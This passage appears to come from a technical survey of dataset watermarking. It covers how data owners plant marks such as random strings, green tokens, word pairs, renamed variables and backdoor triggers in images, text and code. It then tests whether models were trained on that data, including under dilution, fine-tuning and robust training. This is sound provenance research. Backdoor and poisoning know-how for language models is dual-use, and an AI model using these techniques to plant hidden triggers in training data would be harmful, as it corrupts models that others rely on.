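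In the main experiments, 10% of the training images were marked, and the suspect model was a ResNet18. The audit detected the data in all 20 trials on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It did so even when the model returned only its top label and the owner didn't know the true label. The model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

| Dataset | Pairs needed, with probabilities and true labels | Pairs needed, with neither |
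|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,100 | 2,325 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95 | 300 |
| TinyImageNet | 140 | 670 |

Each pair takes 32 queries, because the score averages the model's answers to 16 slightly altered copies of each version. Huang and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per thousand queries. At that price, the CIFAR-100 audit with full information would cost about $5, and the most expensive CIFAR-10 audit about $110.

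These owners contributed thousands of images. If the model is more confident in the published version in 60% of pairs, an owner needs about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Someone with 30 photographs would usually not get a significant result, although the test's false positive rate would still be at most 5%.

*RepoMark* (2025) extends the method to computer code. The owner writes several equivalent versions of every file, publishes one at random, and ranks the published version's loss among all of them. With ten versions, a model that wasn't trained on the files gives an average rank of 5.5. For 100 files, the ranks should add up to about 550, with a standard deviation of about 29, so a total of 480 would have a p-value of roughly 0.007. Ranking first among ten versions is stronger evidence than ranking first among two, so the owner needs fewer files.

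Choosing a separate pattern for each image has a drawback for anyone who wants to mark a subpopulation, because the model then has to retain something about every image. A shared pattern appears in many training images, so the model has many chances to learn it and may respond to it on new images.

### What the owner has to assume and prove

| Test | Source of randomness | Smallest possible p-value | Main assumptions |
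|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test with a margin | Choice of test images | No fixed limit | Innocent models stay below the margin |
| N reference models | Training runs | 1/(N + 1) | An innocent suspect would resemble the reference models |
| M candidate marks or keys | One draw by the owner | 1/M | The draw was uniform, and it affected the model only through the marked data |
| N pairs of versions | N coin tosses by the owner | 1/2^N | The tosses were fair and independent, and the other versions stayed secret |

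The last two tests need much weaker assumptions about the model, but they depend on the owner's honesty. If she waited until the suspect model was public, tried 1,000 keys on it, and claimed that the highest-scoring one was her original key, her p-value would be 0.001 for any model. So she has to be able to prove that she chose the key before she released the data.

She could do this by depositing the key with a notary, or by publishing a SHA-256 hash of it together with the list of candidates and the exact test she plans to run. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but once she discloses the key, anyone can check that it matches the hash. For the two-version audit, she would commit to both versions of each image and the result of each coin toss.

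A dated hash shows that the key is old, but not that the owner drew it at random. A dishonest owner could pick a key she already knew to be warm, or register a thousand keys and later reveal only the best. To rule this out, she could register a single secret number and derive the key by combining it with a public random number drawn afterwards, such as a lottery result. Neither she nor the trainer could then have chosen the key.

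The key also has to stay secret until the test. A trainer who knew it could find and remove the marked examples, and a rival who knew it could add the same mark to other data to make an innocent trainer look guilty. Once the owner reveals the key in a dispute, it is of little use against models trained later. Even sending the unpublished versions to a suspected company's model exposes them, since the company may keep the queries and train on them.

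If the owner meets all these conditions, a small p-value is good evidence that her marked data influenced the model. It doesn't show how the trainer got the data. They may have copied it from her site or bought it in good faith from someone who did.

The owner also has to account for the number of models she tests. If she tests 50 innocent and unrelated models at a threshold of 0.01, she has about a 40% chance of accusing at least one of them. Dividing the threshold by the number of models, which lowers it to 0.0002, keeps the overall risk at or below 1%. With the ranking test, she would then need at least 5,000 keys.

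## How dilution weakens the signal

Trainers often combine data from many sources, so an owner's marked examples may end up as a tiny part of the training set. This mixing of marked and unmarked data is called dilution. Papers usually describe it with one percentage, but it can change three quantities: the marked share of a class, the marked share of all the data, and the number of times the model trains on a marked example.

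Suppose a dataset has 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes, and its owner marks 500 of the 5,000 dog photographs. One trainer makes ten passes over this dataset. Other trainers first add 450,000 unmarked photographs, making the dataset ten times as large.

| What the trainer does | Marked share of "dog" | Marked share of all data | Times the model sees a marked photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the original dataset, ten passes | 10% | 1% | 5,000 |
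| Adds photographs of other things, ten passes | 10% | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| Adds photographs to every class equally, ten passes | 1% | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| Adds photographs to every class equally, one pass | 1% | 0.1% | 500 |

In the simple model with one weight for the mark, all three quantities have some effect. The weight rises each time the model trains on a marked photograph, so the number of times this happens limits how far it can rise. If the trainer penalises large weights, the weight also shrinks at every step, and the marked share of all the data determines where it settles. The marked share of the class matters because clean dog photographs make the model better at recognising dogs by their ears and fur, which leaves less error for the mark to correct.

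The published percentages are therefore hard to compare. The isotope grid on celebrity faces gives shares of a class, but DIP's 1% is a share of the whole dataset. Many experiments also lower the share by marking fewer examples, which reduces all three quantities at once.

### Confidence in a language model

The best measurements of dilution come from text. A language model processes text as tokens and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a probability of coming next. That probability is the model's confidence in the token. The model is trained like a classifier, with the actual next token as the true label.

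Suppose a model gives "black" a probability of 0.2 after "the", and "cat" a probability of 0.5 after "the black". The probability of "black cat" after "the" is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The average loss on the two tokens is (1.61 + 0.69) / 2, or 1.15.

A photograph has one label, but a document of 700 tokens gives the model about 700 predictions to learn from. Marking 0.1% of tokens is therefore not equivalent to marking 0.1% of images.

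### Random strings in a growing dataset

In an early study of dilution in text, *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) appended the same string of random characters to many documents. They then compared a model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. Their models made one pass over the data, so each model trained on the mark once per marked document.

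With 100 million tokens of training text, the signal grew quickly as the number of marked documents rose to about 200, then hardly improved. By then the loss on the string was close to zero and couldn't fall much further. A longer string still helped, because averaging over more characters makes the loss vary less from one unused string to another.

Wei and colleagues then kept the number of marked documents at 256 and enlarged the dataset to as much as 12 billion tokens. At that size, 256 copies of an 80-character string make up about 0.0002% of the text. As the dataset grew, the signal weakened in a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the string barely changed in a model with 410 million.

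The number of sightings was the same throughout, so it can't explain the weaker signal in the small model. Wei and colleagues point to earlier work which found that a model's loss on a random string falls when a training batch contains it and slowly rises again during batches that don't. Unmarked data can therefore partly erase a mark, and a larger dataset leaves more time for this between sightings. The simple model includes no such forgetting except through its penalty on large weights.

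Wei and colleagues checked their results on BLOOM, a much larger language model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. The data contained hashes, which look like random strings, so they could test for these as if someone had planted them. They estimate that they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Even if every character were a token, 90 copies of a 128-character hash would make up about 0.000003% of BLOOM's training text.

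The strength of the signal depended on more than the number of occurrences. One 128-character hash gave an extremely strong signal after only 12 occurrences, while two others gave weak signals despite occurring many times. Those two had most of their occurrences inside a single document, so they appeared in fewer of BLOOM's training batches. An owner would therefore do better to spread a mark over many documents than to repeat it within one.

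### Repetition against share

A random string is easy for a model to memorise but also easy for a trainer to delete. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a less conspicuous mark, extra "green" tokens added by paraphrasing. They marked 1,500 documents about invented events, mixed them into ordinary web text, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 131 million tokens per run.

They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, gave each group its own key, and repeated the documents between 1 and 16 times during training. The text marked with any one key made up between about 0.05% and 6.3% of the training tokens. (The paper calls these figures the watermarked share of each model's training data, but the number of trials implies that most models trained on several groups at once.)

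When models saw the documents only once, detection was close to chance at distinguishing models trained on the marked documents from models trained on the originals. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.56 and 0.60 with 4, 8 or 16 groups. After 16 repetitions, detection was perfect for every group size.

Some combinations of group size and repetition give each key almost the same share of the training data. Comparing them separates repetition from share.

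| Documents per key | Times repeated | Each key's share of training tokens | Typical p-value | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 | 0.43% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 375 | 2 | 0.44% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 188 | 4 | 0.43% | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 94 | 8 | 0.42% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |

The model saw about the same number of marked tokens in every row, but the signal was much stronger when those tokens came from a few documents repeated many times. The area in the first row is very imprecise because it comes from only two marked and two unmarked models. The models in the lower rows also trained on more text marked with other keys, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because detection also improved down the table in a simpler experiment with one key per model.

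Memorisation probably explains much of it. Alice tests Bob's model on the same documents she published, and most of their tokens are green, so a model that has memorised them will usually predict green tokens. Reading one document eight times helps a model memorise more than reading eight documents once each. The model may also have learned a general preference for green tokens, but this test can't distinguish that from memorisation.

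The signal also weakens when the test text is formatted differently from the training text. Training often joins several documents into one long block. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the model on the exact blocks it had trained on, the area under the curve for eight groups and two repetitions rose from 0.71 to 0.997. Alice wouldn't normally know how Bob had joined her documents, so she would lose this part of the signal.

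#### Why the loss detects more

At low shares, tests based on the model's loss worked much better than the watermark. With 16 groups and one repetition, the plain loss had an area of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the watermark. The loss gave only weak evidence about individual samples, with an area of 0.60, but averaging it over the roughly 94 documents in each group made the evidence strong.

At each position, the watermark test records only whether the model's top prediction is green or red, and discards most of the information in the model's output. If training raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.10 to 0.15 but another token remains the top prediction, the loss falls and the count of green tokens doesn't change. Loss-based tests measure that fall, but an owner without calibration samples or reference models can't use them.

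#### Ten billion tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran the experiment with about 10.5 billion training tokens. They trained one set of models from the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B and another from random weights with the same architecture. Each key now marked between 0.005% and 0.077% of the tokens. At the low end, where the model saw each document once, the watermark gave no clear signal from either starting point, though the loss still separated most of the models.

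At the high end, the models saw the marked documents 16 times, as in the fine-tuning experiment with two groups. Both experiments had roughly 8 million marked tokens, but here those tokens' share of the training data was about 80 times lower.

| Starting point | Training tokens | Marked share | Typical p-value after 16 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 131 million | 6.3% | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
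| Pretrained model | 10.5 billion | 0.08% | 0.007 to 0.0002 |
| Random weights | 10.5 billion | 0.08% | 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The ranges cover two ways of spacing the repetitions. The first two rows suggest that the marked documents' share of the training data matters a great deal, even when the number of exposures stays the same. This comparison is rough because the two experiments grouped the documents differently. The last two rows show that the model's starting point also matters. A model that already predicts English well may have less to learn from each marked document, which would fit the weaker effect of easy examples on a mark.

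The weaker results for the pretrained model are also less reliable than their p-values suggest. One of the two keys was the "warm" key from the fine-tuning experiments. With evenly spaced repetitions, the test couldn't fully separate the marked models from the unmarked ones.

Timing had some effect when models trained on each document only once. In the more sensitive test with the original training blocks, models that started from random weights had a typical p-value of 0.13 if the marked documents came early in training and 0.0002 if they came late. This would fit with later, unmarked text partly erasing the mark, but each figure averages only two models.

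### Word pairs in generated text

Alice's test needs the model's prediction at every position in her documents, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) introduces a mark that an owner can detect from generated text alone.

The owner draws 250 random pairs from the common words in her dataset, such as "primarily" and "occurs". A language model then edits her texts so that the two words of a pair appear in the same text more often than before, though not necessarily next to each other. The edits are small, and the model is instructed to make only changes that keep the meaning.

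For the test, she has the suspect model write 20,000 texts and measures the correlation between the occurrences of the two words in each possible pair. A pair passes if this correlation exceeds the one in her original data by at least 0.03. If 10% of all possible pairs pass, about 25 of her 250 secret pairs should pass by chance. If 40 of the secret pairs pass, the p-value is about 0.002. As with key randomisation, the p-value is valid because she drew the secret pairs at random.

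Huang and colleagues marked 1,000 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. They fine-tuned four models on the questions alone, then on mixtures with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 unmarked research paper abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five sets of secret pairs.

| Model | Questions alone | 3.3% of tokens | 1.6% of tokens | 0.7% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
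| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |

Every model trained on the same 1,000 questions three times, so only their share of the data changed. At the lowest share, 0.7%, only the two larger models still had a median p-value below 0.05. This fits the results on random strings, where larger models also did better, though the larger Gemma model only just passed. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the median result at that share wouldn't count as a detection for any of the four models. On the questions alone, the word-pair test gave lower p-values for three of the four models than two older tests, which need the model's token predictions or probabilities.

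The abstracts dilute the dataset, but the owner tests the model by asking it to write a question, and all the ARC-Challenge questions in the fine-tuning data were marked. This resembles the second row of the dog example, where the trainer adds photographs of other things. Mixing in thousands of unmarked science questions would probably weaken the signal more, because the model would learn from them how often the words normally occur together. Huang and colleagues didn't test that case, and they leave pretraining to later work.

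### Joined variable names in code

Source code gives an owner more freedom to make strong marks, because she can rename variables without changing what a program does. *PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) renames a variable by joining the names of two others. If a function contains the names "key" and "iterator", the owner renames another variable "key_iterator". The second part of the name varies from one function to the next, so a trainer has no single suspicious word to search for.

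To test a model, the owner gives it unfinished functions in which the second name is "unknown_token". She counts how often the model completes them with "key_unknown_token", then does the same with functions that don't contain "key". An ordinary model is unlikely to write such a name. Fisher's exact test compares the two proportions and gives the p-value.

The "universal" version of the mark joins the first two variable names in the function, whatever they are, instead of using a fixed first part. It is harder for a trainer to remove, but the model has to learn a general rule rather than a pattern tied to one word.

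The table gives the p-values for DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on more than 400,000 functions in each language.

| Marked share of all functions | Python, "key" | Python, universal | Java, "key" | Java, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰⁴ | 10⁻⁷² | 10⁻²²⁹ | 10⁻¹³² |
| 0.5% | 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁸² |
| 0.2% | 10⁻⁷³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
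| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴⁹ | 1.0 | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 10⁻³⁷ |

Only the universal Python mark failed at 0.1%. The tiny p-values aren't false positive rates, but in the main experiment no model trained on unmarked code gave a p-value below 0.24.

Huang and colleagues lowered the marked share by marking fewer functions rather than by adding unmarked ones, though they present this as a test of dilution. At 0.1%, only about 410 Python functions were marked. A trainer who wanted to dilute a 1% mark to the same share would have to add 3.69 million unmarked functions, and all of the roughly 4,100 marked ones would remain. The experiment therefore reduces how often the model sees the mark much more than real dilution would, although it also leaves less unmarked code to erase the mark.

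The experiments also included marking single software projects within the Python dataset. The marks were easy to detect in a project with about 1,000 suitable functions and in another with about 400. With only 100 functions, two of the three marks failed and the third gave a p-value of 0.029.

The universal mark worked on the project with 400 functions (p-value about 10⁻²³), though it had failed on a similar number of functions from across the dataset. Functions in one project resemble each other, and the owner builds the test from the functions she marked. The rule may be easier to learn for one recognisable kind of code than for code in general. That would fit the poisoning experiments in which networks responded most to groups they already represented as distinct, but the evidence is thin because only one model was trained per case.

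### Is there a critical mass?

Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that the number of marked tokens matters more than their share. They planted secret responses using less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, keeping the number of marked tokens at about 150,000, so the marked share halved each time the dataset doubled. They counted how often the correct secret token was among the model's 20 most probable tokens.

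| Training tokens | Marked share | Secret tokens among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.003% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 0.0015% | 25% |
| 20 billion | 0.00075% | 20% |

These rates are low but far above chance. With about 49,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a model not trained on the marked data would have a given token among its top 20 only 0.04% of the time. If the secret response has five tokens, even one match has a p-value of about 0.002.

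The table supports the idea that the share can fall by a factor of four without much effect. It can't show what the critical mass is, because the number of marked tokens never changes. Results also seem to vary a lot between runs. In another experiment with the same model size, share and response length, 80% of the secret tokens were in the model's top 20.

That second experiment gives some evidence about model size. The rate was 20% for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. The two smaller models trained on equally large datasets, but the largest trained on twice as much data with the same share marked. It therefore trained on twice as many marked tokens, so its size may not account for the whole difference.

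Bouaziz and colleagues' result looks more favourable to the owner than the 10-billion-token runs with green tokens, where the share mattered a lot, but the two kinds of mark are very different. The secret prompt is a meaningless sequence of tokens that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so unmarked documents do little to weaken the response the model has learned, but every unmarked document affects how the model chooses between green and red tokens.

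### When unmarked data strengthens a mark

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the right unmarked data can strengthen a mark. The experiments above all treat unmarked data as either harmless or harmful to the mark.

In an experiment with a small image classifier, researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The rest of the training data included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no clean images of 0 to 4. After training, the patch made the model classify 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the share rose to 60.5%.

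In the first training set, the model could predict the label "7" from either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, because the two always appeared together. The clean images ruled out the shapes as a predictor, so the model had to rely on the patch.

A small regression similar to the one Clarke and colleagues propose makes this more precise. Suppose the model's output for "7" is the sum of a contribution from the digit's shape and one from the patch, and this sum should be 1 on the marked images. A penalty on large weights favours the feature with the larger values, so if the shape feature is three times as large as the patch feature, the shape contributes 0.9 and the patch 0.1. Clean images have the same shapes but a target of 0 for "7", which pushes the shape's contribution towards 0 and the patch's towards 1.

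Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. With the size of the training set fixed, the effect was strongest when an intermediate share of the examples carried the mark and nearly absent when all or none did. The effect still required a minimum number of marked examples. The unmarked examples also had to resemble the marked ones in task and format, since unrelated text did not produce the effect.

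Whether dilution helps a watermark depends on the labels. If the owner gives marked cats the false label "dog", clean cats labeled "cat" show that the mark, not the cat, predicts "dog". Backdoor watermarks and DIP might therefore benefit from some kinds of dilution. SubPopMark and isotopes keep the correct labels, so a clean dog has the same label as a marked one. In the regression, adding clean dogs would weaken the signal by shifting credit from the mark to the ordinary features.

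### From text back to images

Adding unmarked data can shrink the marked share of a dataset without changing how often a model trains on marked images. In SubPopMark's CIFAR-10 example, 50 of the 500 distilled images carry a mark. If a trainer adds them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 original photographs, the marked share falls from 10% to about 0.1%, both of each class and of the whole dataset. Over 50 passes through the data, the model still trains on marked images 2,500 times in total, the same as before.

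The text experiments don't settle whether the mark would survive dilution. Evidence from images is more relevant and not very encouraging. Ren and colleagues found that neither isotopes nor radioactive data worked on CIFAR-10 when 0.1% of the dataset carried a mark, and SubPopMark's patterns are much fainter than an isotope. Yang and colleagues saw changes after as few as one to three marked images, but they used strong patterns. They also measured small shifts in probability, which might not change the accuracy that SubPopMark's test relies on.

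Repetition probably matters for image classifiers as it does for language models. Language models often train on their pretraining data only once, while image classifiers usually go through theirs dozens of times, so an image owner gets repetition without publishing duplicates. A pattern shared by many different photographs adds more repetition, and removing duplicate photographs wouldn't eliminate it.

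The exact thresholds for text and code don't carry over to images. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the model on documents it had trained on, and PuzzleMark built its tests from marked functions. The owner of a marked subpopulation usually adds the mark to new images, so the model has to generalise from the marked images instead of remembering them. A share of marked data large enough for the text test may therefore be too small for the image test.

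The advantage of larger models is also less certain for images. Larger networks didn't always learn rare patterns more easily in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and SubPopMark often did worse on ResNets than on the small ConvNet.

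## How marks fare when the model is trained further

Trainers often fine-tune an already trained model, which means they continue its training on new data. The effect on a mark depends on when the model is trained on the marked data.

Suppose an owner has marked some of her dog photographs. One trainer takes a model pretrained on other pictures and fine-tunes it on her photographs, so the model has to learn the mark late in training. Another trainer starts from a model that has already learned the mark and fine-tunes it on clean photographs, which may make it forget the mark. A third trainer also starts from a marked model but wants it to recognise vehicles, so he replaces the output layer, which computes a score for each label. The new model has no "dog" label, so the owner can't check whether her mark raises that label's probability.

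In the last two cases, finding the mark doesn't show that the model's publisher ever handled the marked data, because the model may have inherited the mark from the one it started from.

### What the simple model predicts

In the simple model, where one weight w connects the mark to the "dog" score, a clean picture gives w no direct push. Only the penalty on large weights makes w fade. If the step size is η and the penalty is λ, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, and

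steps needed to halve w ≈ 0.69 / (η·λ)

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, halving w takes about 139,000 steps, or about 355 passes over a dataset of 50,000 images at 128 images per step. With η = 0.001, it would take ten times as long. Fine-tuning rarely lasts that long, so the simple model predicts that the mark will survive almost intact.

The owner's signal can shrink even if w doesn't. Suppose the mark multiplies the odds of "dog" by 11, which raises a cat picture's dog probability from 0.01 to 0.10. Fine-tuning then makes the model better at recognising cats, so the dog probability without the mark drops to 0.001. The mark still multiplies the odds by 11, but it now raises the probability only to about 0.011, an increase of one percentage point instead of nine.

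A deep network, however, detects the mark with units that also respond to ordinary textures and edges, so clean pictures activate some of them. If a clean picture of a cat has a texture that activates the mark's detector at a tenth of full strength, the texture slightly raises the model's score for "dog", and training lowers w a little in response. Many such pictures could erase the mark much faster than the penalty would, though clean pictures of dogs with the same texture would strengthen it. Fine-tuning can also change the earlier layers so that the detector no longer responds to the mark.

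### Marks in the fine-tuning data

Wenger and colleagues tested whether a pretrained network can still learn isotopes. They took a face recognition network trained on WebFace and fine-tuned only its last one to five layers on FaceScrub. They marked 25 FaceScrub classes, with b = 0.4 and r = 10% of each class.

The verifier could detect the marks when at least three layers were trainable. With three, it detected all of them, and no unused mark scored higher than the true one, though this result isn't strictly a false positive rate.

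If only the last layer can change, the model can only use the features it already has. Training on faces is unlikely to have produced a feature for a teapot blended into someone's cheek, but a model with more trainable layers can develop one. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorised examples left no detectable trace when they retrained only the last layer. However, the face model was also most accurate with three trainable layers, and detection broadly followed accuracy. Marks may therefore have been harder to detect in the models with fewer trainable layers because those models learned less overall.

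The experiments with green tokens and word pairs showed that language models can learn marks during fine-tuning too. Wang and colleagues also tested the hard version of DIP on GPT-2, using "NDSS" and "SSDN" as the two target words. After fine-tuning, 79% to 97% of the model's responses to marked text contained at least one of these words.

The test based on the words alone never gave a p-value below 0.6, and only the test of the ratio between the two words gave significant results. An unmarked model would hardly ever write "NDSS" in response to ordinary text, so the p-values are probably high because the test is poor rather than because the mark is weak. Counting how often marked and unmarked models produce either word would be simpler and probably more sensitive.

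### Clean data after the mark

To test whether further training would remove isotopes, Wenger and colleagues continued training marked CIFAR-100 models on unrelated face photographs from FaceScrub, which they resized and gave the labels of the marked classes. The models' accuracy at recognising the original objects in those classes fell much faster than the rate at which the marks were detected.

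This kind of fine-tuning is unusual, since few trainers would want a model to label faces as bicycles. A company updating its model is more likely to add new photographs of bicycles. Wenger and colleagues warn that long retraining on data similar to the original could make a model forget the marks, because the marks aren't among the core features of a class, but they leave testing this to future work.

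The clearest case of forgetting comes from work on text. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2025) considers a company whose language model writes text that other people use to train their own models. The company marks the text as its model writes it, then looks for the mark in those other models' output.

They tried four marks of this kind. One favours green tokens, as in the experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Another substitutes an unusual word, such as "ikun" for reporters in news items or the French "personne2" for a speaker in a conversation. The third puts the whole text into the present continuous tense, and the fourth puts it into the passive voice. They trained T5, Qwen and Vicuna models, with between 7 and 11 billion parameters, to write news items and summarise conversations.

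The table shows the percentage of generated texts that carried each mark, before and after further fine-tuning on clean, real data. The last column covers models trained only on real data. The green-token figures cover only news items, because most of the models barely learned that mark from the shorter summaries.

| Mark | Before clean fine-tuning | After, T5 and Qwen | After, Vicuna | Never marked |
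|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tokens | 46–72% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Unusual word | 92–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Present continuous | 100% | 8–28% | 22–84% | 4–26% |
| Passive voice | 100% | 8–40% | 82–98% | 10–20% |

The unusual words disappeared completely. In T5 and Qwen, the present continuous fell back to about its normal frequency, while the passive voice remained somewhat more common than normal in several cases. Vicuna seems to have kept the grammatical marks much better, but those results are doubtful because all six of its rates above 80% also appear unchanged in the results of a separate experiment that shrank the models instead of fine-tuning them.

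These marks are tendencies in the model's output, unlike a pattern in a photograph. Training on a clean picture without the pattern gives no direct signal to change how the model responds to the pattern. But each time a clean news item has an ordinary name where the model would have written "ikun", training lowers the probability of "ikun".

That explanation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues also marked the inputs of text classifiers, either with trigger words or by rewriting the text as three-line poems. The classifiers originally assigned more than 90% of marked texts to the chosen class. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this rate sharply but left accuracy on clean text fairly stable. Ordinary news items and film reviews aren't written as three-line poems, so under that explanation the rate should have fallen much more slowly. The network may have detected the poems through features it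 also used for ordinary text.

#### The cost of fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues argue that clean fine-tuning makes the quality of generated text unstable. They measure quality by the text's similarity to human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by its perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. In their example, they fine-tuned a Qwen model that had learned the unusual word. Afterward, the similarity score of its text fell from 0.631 to 0.605, and the perplexity rose from 18.8 to 28.0.

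However, this was the only one of the 12 models with that mark whose similarity fell. Similarity stayed the same in two and improved in nine. Perplexity rose in six and fell in the other six. The results vary, but they don't show that fine-tuning usually makes the model worse.

Liu and colleagues also point out that people often train on generated text because they don't have enough real data, and fine-tuning the mark away requires real data. This is a better reason to expect some marks to survive, though it doesn't apply to a trainer who has both kinds of data.

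### A new output layer

Replacing the output layer removes w but may leave the features that detect the mark. The new layer starts with random weights, and training on clean data does little to connect those features to any particular label. The mark could then push the model towards an arbitrary label or have no visible effect. But if the network represents the mark as something dog-like, the mark may keep some of its old effect on a new label such as "wolf".

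In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested marks in contrastive learning, which pretrains a network without labels. The network takes two randomly cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph and learns to give them similar features. A trainer can later fine-tune the network with labels for a particular task.

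Their test doesn't require knowing which label the mark belongs to. The owner takes photographs from many classes and calculates the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for each pair. She then adds the mark to all the photographs and repeats the calculation. Clean pictures of ships, cats and frogs should produce rather different outputs, but their marked versions should produce more similar ones if the model has learned the mark. The signal is the increase in average similarity, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.27, for example, gives a signal of 0.17.

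Dai and colleagues adapted four backdoor methods as marks:

- SSL-Backdoor pastes a small patch onto the image.
- CTRL adds a faint, fixed pattern to its colours.
- BLTO optimises its marks against a simulation of contrastive training.
- NA joins a patched picture to a picture of the chosen class.

The researchers pretrained networks on marked CIFAR-10 images using four versions of contrastive learning. They then fine-tuned the networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 or from two other sets of photographs, STL10 and ImageNette. The table shows the range of the signal in the models' probabilities. It omits one of the four versions for CTRL because that network never learned the mark.

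| Mark | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned on STL10 | Fine-tuned on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLTO | 0.14–0.20 | 0.17–0.38 | 0.26–0.43 |
| NA | 0.35–0.84 | 0.28–0.83 | 0.33–0.68 |
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.03–0.06 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.02–0.20 |
| CTRL | 0.26–0.31 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.03–0.12 |

BLTO's signal was stronger on both new datasets for all four versions, while CTRL's fell by more than half. Dai and colleagues suggest that BLTO ties its marks closely to the features of the chosen class, and that fine-tuning preserves those features because they are distinctive. CTRL's pattern is unrelated to the class's features, so they think the network soon loses the learned link between the pattern and the class.

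They didn't test this explanation, and SSL-Backdoor is a counterexample. Its patch is as unrelated to the class as CTRL's pattern, but its signal mostly held or grew. The patch may have lasted because it is easier to see, which is also their explanation for NA.

CTRL's signal also faded less than "forgotten" implies. Dai and colleagues suggest a detection threshold between 0.04 and 0.06 for this mark on CIFAR-10, and five of the six CTRL results on the new datasets are still above 0.06.

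The increase for BLTO also calls for some caution, because the CIFAR-10 column is for another fine-tuned model, not the same model before fine-tuning, and the signal may be larger on some tasks than on others. Networks pretrained and fine-tuned on clean STL10 or ImageNette gave signals below 0.04 for the BLTO mark, so the high values probably come from the marked data. A better control would be a network pretrained on clean CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on the new datasets.

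The new tasks were also somewhat related to the old one. The example marks were on trucks, and both new datasets contain a truck class (garbage trucks in ImageNette), so the old response could transfer to a label in the new output layer. A task without vehicles would be a harder test.

### DIP under augmentation, cleaning and robust training

Trainers can also weaken a mark before or during the original training, often without knowing it is there. Wang and colleagues tested DIP under these conditions on CIFAR-10, marking their usual 1% of the dataset.

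Ordinary augmentation had little effect on the marks. The trainer rotated the training images by up to 10 degrees, cropped them or changed their brightness by up to 20%. With the soft version, the model still made the target label the second most probable one on 92% to 95% of marked images. With the hard version, it gave one of the two false labels to 94% to 96% of them.

Three data-cleaning methods also had limited success. The first flagged 4% of datasets with hard DIP marks and none with soft ones, but 58% of those with Li and colleagues' single-target backdoor. The second flagged neither version of DIP.

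The third method ranks images by how suspicious they look. It reduced the share of hard DIP images from 1% to 0.41% of the dataset, which was still enough for verification. For soft DIP, its area under the ROC curve was 0.38, far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the marked images looked less suspicious than the clean ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, but a trainer who knew about the pattern could reverse the ranking and get 0.62.

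Robust training changes the learning procedure and leaves the training data as it is. The table shows the success rates under four such procedures. The first, DP-SGD, adds noise to each update to protect the privacy of individual examples. The other three are designed to stop a model from learning backdoors. The change in clean accuracy is averaged over all the watermarks in the comparison.

| Procedure | Change in clean accuracy | Soft DIP | Hard DIP | Single-target backdoor |
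|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | −5.7 points | 89.5% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| ABL | −0.6 points | 94.2% | 91.5% | 28.9% |
| NONE | −7.0 points | 95.9% | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| CBD | −5.5 points | 92.4% | 76.6% | 2.9% |

Both versions of DIP remained detectable under all four procedures. ABL looks for examples that the model learns unusually quickly, and DIP's conflicting labels probably slow that learning. Hard DIP's mark weakened more under NONE and CBD, but those procedures also reduced the model's accuracy by several points.

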